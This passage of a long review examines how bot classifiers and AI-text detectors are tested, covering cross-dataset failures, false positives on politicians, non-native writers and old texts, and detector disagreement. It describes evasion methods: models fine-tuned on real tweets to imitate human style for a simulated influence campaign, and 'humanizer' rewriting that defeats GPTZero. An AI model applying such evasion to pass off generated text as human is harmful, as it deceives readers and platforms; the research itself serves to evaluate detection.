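The forest that had not seen twibot-2020 had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on accounts from the datasets it had trained on and 0.55 on twibot-2020. Guessing would score 0.5. At 0.55, the true-positive rate s exceeds the false-positive rate f by only 0.1, which is too little for a dependable bot count unless f is known very precisely. Scores on five other datasets were between 0.52 and 0.57. The three good results, for cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and midterm-2018, are less encouraging than they look because these datasets share accounts with others or came from collectors who used similar methods. When Hays and colleagues trained on a single dataset and tested on another, some forests did worse than guessing, which can happen if bots are hyperactive in one dataset and nearly silent in the other.

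To keep the datasets comparable, however, Hays and colleagues gave the forests only four numbers per account: followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships. Botometer uses many more features and might have carried over better to other datasets.

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, had already run a similar test with 30 features. They assembled over 1.5 million bots of about twenty kinds, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. They collected human accounts by starting from one real user and following lists of friends outwards for up to four steps. A classifier trained on a mixture of these accounts was almost 98% accurate. They then left one kind of bot out of the training data at a time (the title stands for "leave one botnet out"), and the classifier caught an average of 55% of the missing kind. In a second version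 with 500 bots of each kind, the average was 57.5%, but the classifier caught fewer than 1% of one large group of social spambots.

Echeverría and colleagues are too harsh in calling the 55% almost as bad as random. It is the share of bots caught, and in the main test their best classifier flagged only about 1% of human accounts, so a flag was still evidence that an account was a bot. But the human accounts always came from the same crawl, so the test could not show how often the classifier would flag other kinds of people. Hays and colleagues changed the bots and the humans at the same time, and their results were closer to chance.

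Adding a few examples of a new kind of bot to the training data sometimes raised the classifier's sensitivity to it sharply. For the spambots that the classifier had almost completely missed, eight examples raised sensitivity to 72%, and 32 raised it to 95%. For bots caught by honeypots, 256 examples raised it only from 80% to 84%. Someone also has to find the first examples by other means. Echeverría and colleagues also ran Botometer on their collection. It scored 97% of one set of fake followers above 0.5, but only 3% of the "bursty bots", which posted a few links to blacklisted sites right after signing up and then stopped posting.

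The separate forests in Botometer's version 4 solve the problem only if each dataset is a fair sample of its type of bot. Hays and colleagues checked this by training shallow decision trees to identify which dataset a bot had come from, among bots of the same type. For spammers from seven datasets, the trees were right 97% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would give less than 0.15. One group of spammers tweeted in Italian, for example, and the accounts in another had mostly liked several tweets. For two collections of fake followers, a tree with a single question was right 97% of the time. A forest for "spammers" therefore learned to recognise particular groups of spammers, and collecting more datasets in the same way would probably not have changed that.

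Hays and colleagues took the labels in all these datasets as correct, although people had labelled most of the datasets by inspecting accounts. They cite evidence that people tend to judge accounts to be bots when they dislike the opinions expressed. Any such labelling errors would be in addition to the problems Hays and colleagues measured.

### Commercial text detectors on unfamiliar texts

Benchmarks of AI text mostly avoid the labelling problem. Researchers can take human texts written before ChatGPT and generate the rest with a language model, so they know which are which. The texts may still be unrepresentative.

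Jabarian and Imas's test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote 1,992 passages of similar length on the same topics. The economists then ran three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, which OpenAI had built on the RoBERTa model to recognise GPT-2's output.

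To compare the detectors, they proposed a measure called a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate an institution will accept, say 0.5%. The researcher sets each detector's threshold to keep false positives on a set of human texts at or below the cap, then compares how many AI texts each detector misses. A common threshold would be of little use to an institution because every company scales its scores differently. A school worried about false accusations would choose a low cap, while a website fighting fake reviews might accept a higher one.

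The ranges in the table run from the easiest to the hardest of the four language models.

| Detector | False-positive rate at threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed at threshold 0.5 | Missed under a 0.01% cap | Missed under a 0.5% cap | Missed under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 7–51% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
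| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero missed 100% of AI passages when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%, but only a few human passages caused this result. It flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all its scores must lie close to 0 or 1. The 0.5% cap allows nine false positives, and GPTZero could meet it only with a threshold so high that it flagged nothing. A cap of 1% did not affect its normal performance.

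The corpus is also too small to test the strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01%. One false positive among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, which is what Pangram and OriginalityAI had in that column. Pangram had no false positives at a threshold of 0.5, which is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% and so can't confirm the company's own figure of 1 in 10,000.

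Jabarian and Imas also report error rates at the threshold that maximises s − f in each genre. They calculated these thresholds on the test passages, and Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Nobody using the detector would know these values in advance, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide to how it will perform on new texts.

The corpus also has some easy cues. Some of the old novels lack full stops, and because reading grade rises with sentence length, the human excerpts averaged a reading grade of 45, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions. The generated passages also include a refusal. Asked to write on the topic of a joking blog post, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it would prefer not to make jokes about people with dwarfism, and the appendix prints this reply as an example of its short texts. Jabarian and Imas do not report how well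 a shallow decision tree would do on their corpus, but it might do rather well.

However, this matters much less here than it did for Twitter. The bot classifiers scored highly because they had trained on the same collections they were tested on, with the same quirks. Pangram and GPTZero had trained on other data, so this test is more like the one in which Hays and colleagues left a dataset out. Pangram's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99, whereas the forests' had mostly fallen close to 0.5. The main doubt is whether the training data were separate from the benchmark. Its human passages come from public collections such as Project Gutenberg and Yelp reviews, and a company may have trained its detector on some of them. That would inflate the detector's score on this benchmark and distort any estimate of AI text on the web that relied on the benchmark's error rates.

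The open-source detector was trained to recognise text from a 2019 model, and it performed poorly on newer texts. It flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-generated, and its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the genre and the model.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 randomly chosen human texts from RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024 and that was then the largest and hardest of its kind. RAID's human texts include research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, all from before 2022. Both detectors classified all 200 as human. The researchers suspected that text from newer models would be harder to detect, so they had such models write in the same categories, and both detectors identified all of it as AI-generated. Zero errors on 200 human texts is still consistent with a false-positive rate of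 up to 1.5%, and RAID has been public long enough for companies to train on it. Even so, the results agree with Jabarian and Imas's findings.

Benchmarks that a company builds for its own product deserve more suspicion. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reported that OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 9.24% of human texts and that GPTZero missed 10.02% of AI texts. In Jabarian and Imas's test a year later, OriginalityAI wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human texts and GPTZero missed at most 2.9% of AI texts at the usual threshold. The rivals may have improved, or the 2024 texts may have been harder for them. Either way, the 2024 figures did not predict how the rivals would do on another set of texts. Pangram's own good results did hold up in independent testing.

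### What a detector learns from one collection

Detectors trained on a single collection behave much more like the bot classifiers. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built one from 30 measurable features of style, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the number of repeated phrases. On benchmarks from two detection competitions, it came close to the leading entries, with F1 scores of 0.97 on PAN CLEF and 0.80 on COLING. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The detector's performance fell substantially when they trained it on one collection and tested it on another, or on text from a different language model.

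To find out why, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that splits each score into the contribution of each feature. The features that mattered most on PAN CLEF were largely different from those that mattered most on COLING. This makes sense because the human texts came from different sources. Many in PAN CLEF are fiction, and others come from writers who had been asked to disguise their style, while those in COLING come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers. A detector trained to distinguish human fiction from AI text learns little about encyclopedia articles. The researchers also found that the features which best separated human and AI text within one collection were the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting or length.

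This is a milder form of the earthquake problem. The labels were correct, but the detector partly learned how someone had put the collection together. The result does not transfer directly to Pangram or GPTZero, which are not built on 30 handmade features, but it is a good reason to distrust any detector tested only on data from the same collection as its training data.

### Texts with two authors

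Jabarian and Imas's corpus contains only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Twitter benchmarks had a similar gap, most visibly twibot-2020, which excluded accounts that the labellers could not agree on. Both leave out the difficult cases in between, which make up a good part of real use.

AITDNA, the benchmark that Dycke and colleagues built from their logged writing sessions, consists largely of texts written partly by people and partly by language models. Each participant wrote one text alone and then three with the help of a language model, chosen at random from five that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The texts were mostly essays of 350 to 450 words. The writer could ask the model to continue the text or revise a selected passage, and could accept or reject its suggestions. The researchers can tell from the log whether each token is human, AI, or mixed, as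 when a model corrects a word that a person typed.

With this record a researcher can create labels to suit any definition. For a whole text or a single sentence, the rule is

label as AI if (number of AI tokens ÷ number of all tokens) ≥ τ

where τ is the cut-off. An essay in which a model wrote 40% of the tokens counts as AI text at τ = 0.3 and as human text at τ = 0.5, although not a word has changed. Another definition disregards who wrote the words and compares them with a large collection of human writing. Because the result depends so much on the definition, the high error rates that Dycke and colleagues measured for Pangram and GPTZero do not contradict the near-zero rates on single-author texts. A university that allows some help from AI needs to know the former, and a publisher looking for wholly generated books can mostly rely on the latter.

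Detectors that agree on fully human and fully AI-written text can disagree widely on text in between. Pangram and GPTZero can each label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) ran both on peer reviews that people had written and a language model had polished. Pangram classified 74.7% of these reviews as human, and GPTZero 10.5%. How researchers treat "mixed" also affects the false-positive rate. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate on essays from before ChatGPT was very low, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted less confident verdicts.

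The gap between benchmarks and real texts also appears in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. If GPTZero missed AI text in newspapers as rarely as in Jabarian and Imas's corpus, it should have missed at most about 15 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. Either Pangram wrongly flagged dozens of articles or GPTZero misses far more AI text in real newspapers, perhaps because journalists edit what the model gives them. Comparing the detectors can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the articles were written.

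### New generators and short posts

A new language model could cause problems for a text detector, as a new botnet did for a bot classifier. Results on RAID's categories suggest that companies that sell detectors have mostly kept up with the well-known models so far. Models that someone has adapted in private are much harder to keep up with.

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the role of someone running a political influence campaign on Twitter. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on topics such as abortion, Brexit and climate change, and generated 505,159 AI tweets on the same topics. Some came from ordinary models, and others from models the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 800 or 2,000 real tweets to imitate their style. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model and took at most three hours.

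The first test gave detection ideal conditions by using a classifier trained on output from the same model it had to detect. Its accuracy was 99.9% on tweets that the ordinary GPT-4o wrote from a short description of a topic and an opinion, but 71.6% on tweets from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. GPTZero, which had no information about the fine-tuned model, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than chance because half of the tweets were written by humans. The 250 human participants were right 61% of the time about the ordinary model's tweets and 54% of the time about the fine-tuned model's.

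Training on output from similar models helped only partly. For the smallest model, fine-tuned on 800 tweets, the ideal classifier was 86.4% accurate, while a classifier trained on output from the same model fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets was 78.2% accurate. Training on output from ordinary models was nearly useless, with accuracy between 50% and 56%. This matches the leave-one-botnet-out result, but here a few examples may not be enough to close the gap, since even the ideal classifier had trouble.

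The experiment is limited as a test of detectors. Tweets are among the hardest texts to classify, the researchers did not test Pangram, and an accuracy of 50% could come from a detector that flags every tweet or from one that flags none. The fine-tuned tweets also differed from human ones. An accuracy of 71.6% on equal numbers of both means that s − f was 0.43, so the total variation distance between them was at least that large. But the experiment shows that a detector's performance on the standard chatbots is a poor guide to its performance against an opponent who makes a small effort. Dawkins and colleagues were only trying to sound like Twitter, not to evade detection.

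People who do try to evade detection can use "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to make it look human. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed between a quarter and three quarters of them, depending on the genre and model. Pangram missed at most 5%, and none of the novels. But even Pangram had more trouble with very short texts. Among passages under 50 words, it wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews as AI. These rates are rough because there were only about 160 such passages, but they are far above 1 in 10,000.

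Social bots that use language models post short texts that imitate human writing, and the generator is unknown. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of tweets from AI-driven bots that researchers had found operating on Twitter. Two existing social media detectors had ROC-AUCs of at least 0.97 on text like their training data, but 0.58 and 0.62 on Fox8-23. The team's own detectors, trained on Reddit and Telegram messages imitated by two language models, fell from about 0.97 on their own data to about 0.72 on Fox8-23. Longer messages were easier to classify, and messages from the larger model were harder to detect than those from the smaller one.

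Their results improved greatly when they classified accounts instead of single messages, by averaging the scores of all of an account's messages. The best detector then reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on Fox8-23, and about 0.97 with only 20 messages per account. Chakraborty and colleagues' theory predicts this gain.

Fox8-23 contains only bots that gave themselves away, for example by posting a message that revealed the language model behind the account, so it has no examples of more careful bots. It also predates today's better language models. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors which do well on it may do poorly on more advanced bots. The honeypots of 2009 had a similar gap, since they caught only the spammers who approached them.

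## Tests on accounts and texts known to be human

Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate directly using only accounts or texts known to be human, because every flag is then an error. This test does not measure sensitivity, the share of bots or AI texts that a detector catches, so a detector that never flagged anything would pass.

### Politicians and self-declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that were clearly human or clearly bots. The human accounts belonged to 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 accounts from Botwiki, a website that preserves creative Twitter bots, and from similar sources, plus 27 bots that tweeted in German. They added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand and used for training, for a total of 4,134. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, a script requested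 a score for every account once a day.

They expected Botometer to do rather well, because real Twitter data are messier than their test data. They averaged each account's scores over the three months. The ROC-AUC was 0.93 for the American politicians and the bots, but 0.77 for the German politicians and the same bots. On the accounts from the training data it was 0.86, below the 0.94 that the developers had published. On all these data combined, with 15% bots, a threshold of 0.76 gave a precision of 59% and a sensitivity of 20%. Using the CAP instead did not help much. At a CAP threshold of 0.25, which one published study had used, Botometer caught 29% of the bots with a precision of 55%. With only German politicians as the humans, it caught 18% with a precision of 30%.

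Since the bots were the same in both comparisons, the gap between 0.93 and 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used a score that leaves out language-dependent features, so the gap is not simply due to errors in processing German. They point to a lack of suitable training data for languages other than English.

The Botometer team objected that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated and therefore correctly flagged. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected all 27 politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76 and found one that was partly automated. That politician had linked her Facebook account to Twitter, so her Facebook posts appeared there automatically. Even under the developers' broad definition of a bot, 26 of the 27 flags were errors. Most of the wrongly flagged politicians were largely inactive and had not tweeted during the test, so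 Botometer had little recent behaviour to measure.

An account's result could also depend on the day it was scored. The table gives the share of accounts that scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another.

| Accounts | Crossed a score of 0.76 | Crossed a CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots from the training data | 13.9% | 17.7% |
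| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans from the training data | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Botometer scored an account from its latest tweets, so the score changed as the account posted. A researcher who scored the same accounts a week apart could get two different lists of bots, and nobody could check the first list by running the program again. Text detectors hardly have this problem, because a finished essay stays the same and its score should change only when the detector's developer updates it.

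### Why Congress suddenly passed

Gallwitz and Kreil also ran Botometer on lists of people whose existence was beyond doubt. In April 2018, it gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above the middle of the scale. In May 2019, it flagged only 0.4% of them. That same month, they tried other lists, including two of known bots:

| List, May 2019 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% |
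| Nobel laureates | 12% |
| Female directors | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% |
| Bots listed by *New Scientist* | 64% |
| Bots listed by Botwiki | 39.3% |

Botometer flagged the agency's staff almost as often as Botwiki's bots. If an account came from one of these two groups, a flag would multiply the odds that it was a bot by only about 1.1.

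The list of members of Congress has a false-positive rate at least 26 times lower than any other human list. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added the members' accounts to the training data as examples of humans. This would explain the sudden drop, because a random forest can almost memorise its training cases. If the trees keep splitting until each branch ends in a few accounts with the same label, a member's account that was in the training data and has changed little since will mostly end up in branches labelled "human". The low score would then reflect the label the developers supplied, and would not show that the program has learned to recognise people.

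A milder possibility is that the forest learned what a legislator's account looks like, since members of Congress resemble one another on Twitter and some of them were in its training data. That would be real learning, but of little help to a journalist at dpa. A test on people who entered Congress after the developers had collected their data could have distinguished between the two explanations.

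The evidence for either is circumstantial. Training on an account did not guarantee a correct score, as the 0.86 on the training accounts shows. But the suspicion also affects Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results, since they scored Congress in the same spring. Their 0.93 for American politicians may be too high, and part of the gap they attribute to language may exist because nobody had trained Botometer on the German parliament.

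Lists of this kind have two other weaknesses. First, an account that belongs to a real person can still be partly automated. Gallwitz and Kreil count it as an error that Botometer gave President Biden's two accounts a score of 3.8 out of 5 in May 2022, but staff run such accounts and may schedule the posts. Second, the people on the lists are public figures or professionals, whose behavior varies much less than that of ordinary users. Gallwitz and Kreil acknowledge this, and then inspected the accounts that Botometer flagged in published studies.

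### A date instead of a list

Twitter was never known to be free of bots, so bot researchers had to establish for each account that a person ran it. In practice this restricted them to people with a public identity. By contrast, almost all text written before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 is human, because few ordinary writers used a language model before then.

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, set the cutoff earlier, at the release of GPT-2 in 2019. They point out that this date works even for text that bots posted. Until then, bots mostly retweeted, linked to or copied what people had written, because they were poor at writing their own text. So even if a bot account posted a tweet in 2017, a person almost certainly wrote it.

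Identifying human texts by date has clear advantages over identifying human accounts from a list of politicians. Nobody has to judge whether a text looks human, and the supply of human text is very large. Most importantly, the control texts can come from the same source as the texts in question. A university can run a detector on essays its students wrote for the same assignment in 2019, and a newspaper can use its own archive. A bot researcher measuring how often Botometer flagged the followers of German parties had no earlier, bot-free set of followers to test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test on old copies of web pages, in which Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages.

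### Non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test on human text. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no errors on the American essays, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

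The researchers attributed the false positives to low perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's entropy, which is the average log-probability of its tokens with the sign reversed. That average is the simplest of the predictability tests. Machine text usually has low perplexity, but so does the prose of someone with a limited vocabulary, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged had especially low perplexity. Schnell recounts that when the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

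These figures describe the detectors of early 2023, and newer ones have done better on the same essays. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran both sets through Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged none of the American essays and 23.1% of the TOEFL essays, compared with 48% for the best detector in 2023. The gap is still large, and perplexity does not explain it, because Plagramme's scores on these essays were almost unrelated to their entropy. Something else in the essays triggered the flags, and nobody has identified it.

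Al Ali and colleagues found no such gap in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of 100 essays by learners of Czech and 1% of 100 by Czech schoolchildren. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of 29 learners and one of 29 native pupils. These samples are too small to rule out a modest bias, but they rule out a rate anywhere near 61%. The learners' essays had a higher entropy than the native ones (3.48 against 3.19), because misspelt words are hard for a language model to predict. A learner's limited vocabulary lowers the entropy, but grammatical errors raise it, and the errors evidently matter more in Czech, with its complicated word endings.

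Invisible formatting can distort a test of bias, as Al Ali and colleagues found with one of the detectors they trained themselves. At first it seemed to discriminate against learners, since it correctly classified 71.6% of the native pupils' essays but only 52.4% of the learners'. However, the pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, which the detector had come to associate with human text. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced these with ordinary spaces, the pupils' figure fell to 42.4%, below that of the learners.

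The results for English are mixed. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), the detectors more often labelled essays by learners of English as machine-generated. By contrast, Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. The company Turnitin responded to the 2023 findings by reporting that its detector made significantly more errors on non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words (*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026).

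It is also hard to tell, when comparing two groups, whether a difference comes from the writers or from the circumstances in which they write. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that text may look more machine-like the stricter the rules it follows. Candidates in a language exam write to a formula, which eighth-graders at school may not do. Part of the gap between Liang and colleagues' two sets may therefore have come from the exam, and the sets also differed in age, subject and country.

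### The same text before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this difficulty by comparing each text with a corrected version of itself. They used 135,389 documents that non-native writers had sent to an English editing service, together with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. Of these, 104,752 date from 2018 to 2022 and serve as a human control. The editors' additions and deletions amounted to a median of 17.5% of the original length. Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions:

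| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple measures of predictability | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extreme false positive rates reflect the thresholds more than the quality of the detectors. Park and colleagues converted every detector's raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. A method that flags 100% of human texts at 0.5 needs a different threshold. The test included no texts known to be AI-generated, so a rate near zero could equally come from an excellent detector or from one that flags hardly anything.

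The effect of the editing is more informative, since the author and content stay the same. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which measure predictability, flagged more texts after the editors had corrected them, while MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged fewer than half as many as before. The rise fits the Czech finding, since correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable. Fast-DetectGPT is therefore more likely to flag a scholar's text if she pays someone to correct her English.

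Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, so their results do not carry over to Pangram or GPTZero. The results do show that AI detectors have no common false-positive rate, so reliability has to be judged separately for each detector.

### Comments on Reddit and YouTube

Dutta and colleagues applied the same idea to informal writing. They collected comments from political forums on Reddit and from the YouTube channels of three American news networks, keeping those with more than 50 tokens because the detectors did even worse on shorter ones. Although their argument rests on text from before GPT-2, the comments date from 2019, the year of its release. A few could in theory be machine-written, but not enough to matter for the rates that they found:

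| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |

RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. Ghostbuster combines word probabilities from several weaker models. Both detectors had a false-positive rate of 1% on the data for which Dutta and colleagues had tuned them, but about 10% or more on real comments. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of Park and colleagues' academic texts but 15–21% of these comments, which were far shorter and less formal.

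Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors flag liberal comments slightly more often than conservative ones, but the evidence is mixed. RADAR and RAIDAR flagged the Democrats' forum more often than the Republicans', Binoculars flagged the two about equally often, and Ghostbuster flagged the Republicans' more. On YouTube, all three detectors in the main comparison flagged comments under videos from MSNBC, a liberal channel, two to four percentage points more often than comments under Fox News videos. But RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged comments under videos from CNN, which the researchers also count as liberal, less often than those under Fox videos. Most of the differences on YouTube are within the margin of error.

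The detectors also disagreed on Black users' discussions. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter more than either political forum, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it less. Results were more consistent for comments about LGBTQ+ people, which RADAR, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster all flagged more often than the general comments on each of the three channels. Ghostbuster flagged 27–30% of them, compared with 17–21% of the general comments. But the sample was small, with 1,651 such comments from 2019 and 2024 combined.

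Dutta and colleagues ask whether such detectors are ready for use and answer with "a resounding no". That is fair for the ones they tested, all of which came from research groups. They tried to improve RAIDAR by collecting human comments that it had wrongly flagged, adding them to its training data as human examples, and repeating the process. They did openly and deliberately what may have happened with the members of Congress. The false-positive rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on the Fox comments, but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on the MSNBC comments. Both drops are much smaller than the one from 47% to 0.4% for the members of Congress.

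### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Commercial detectors did much better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each contained about five essays of 250 to 500 words. They treated all applications from the first three years as human-written, including those from 2022, which were due one day after ChatGPT's release. The ranges in the table cover those three years.

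| What counts as AI | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

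Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use multiplied the errors of both programs, Pangram's more than GPTZero's. The programme prohibited any use of AI, so an admissions office that enforced its rule literally would have to act on "mixed" verdicts too. Using Pangram, it would have accused up to 12% of honest applicants. Isley and colleagues used only the strictest labels in their main analysis.

Errors on different essays by the same person were only slightly correlated. If they had been independent, an error rate of 2.8% per essay would have meant at least one wrong flag for 13.2% of applicants. The actual figure was 11.9%.

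The researchers also tested for the bias against non-native English writers reported in 2023, and found no sign that GPTZero made more errors on international applicants or on those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. This is better evidence about current practice than the TOEFL essays, because the applicants were writing something a university might check. But applicants to a competitive graduate programme probably write better English than most learners.

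Some labels also depended on text left over from file conversion. Converting the essays to plain text had left formatting marks, page headers and the wording of the essay questions in them. When the researchers removed these, 1,015 labels changed (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to something else. This is not an error rate, because the collection includes essays written after ChatGPT's release, some of which a model did write. But an office that pastes whole files into a detector will get some flags that have nothing to do with the writer's prose.

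The rate for 2022 was the highest of the three years in every column. This may be due to chance, or a few applicants may already have used an earlier language model. A cutoff date makes AI text very unlikely but not impossible.

### Famous texts and memorised answers

Old texts are also the ones a detector is most likely to have been trained on, because companies use large collections of human writing, most of which predates ChatGPT. veryfineprint describes the worst case, in which a detector labels any text it recognizes as old "human" and everything else "AI". Such a detector would do very well on classic novels but be useless. In the summer of 2026, after Pangram flagged the winning story of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize but none of the earlier winners, a Reddit commenter said that Pangram had almost certainly trained on the earlier ones.

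To test this, the blogger bought 45 old books that had no digital edition, cut off their spines, scanned them and ran all 2.9 million words through Pangram. The program divided the text into 8,029 segments and flagged four, one as AI and three as AI-assisted. In all four, the AI software that converted the scans into text had invented tables on blank pages, in one case in Chinese. Pangram therefore made no errors on the authors' own words.

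At the company's figure of 1 in 10,000, one would expect 0.8 errors in 8,029 segments, so finding none is consistent with that figure, but also with a rate of up to about 1 in 2,700. The test makes it very unlikely that Pangram depends on having memorised particular books, but it could still be recognising the style of a period. A detector that had learned to label mid-century romance novels as human would pass without having seen any of these 45, and could still fail on a romance that a person wrote last month.

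Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used newer text to examine memorisation. They asked general-purpose language models such as Claude and Gemini whether a person or an AI had written each document, and compared the results with Pangram 4.1's. On 9,687 English documents that were reliably human, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Even with zero errors in 9,687, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,200. The researchers had removed all non-English texts and some old web pages because they suspected machine translation or added AI summaries. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

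These documents came from public benchmarks, so the models could have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues therefore added 200 stories that people had published, or models had generated, after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also checked whether the language models relied on dates. Claude Opus 5.5 argued in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts that a date in the text placed it before the arrival of language models. Opus correctly classified 80.3% of the texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, but only 35.4% of those for which it used this argument.

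To test whether the dates decided the verdict, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who had the ideas, no more than when the same prompt was run twice. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did rely on dates, and it changed 29 of its verdicts on who had the ideas from human to AI.

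A different form of memory remains a concern for the general-purpose models, because they often recognise the author, which is Desai and colleagues' main finding. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Recognising a well-known writer is good grounds for a model to answer "human", but those grounds are missing when the writer is an unknown student. Famous authors are therefore a poor control for such a model, even if the text is new to it.

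### Controls lose their value over time

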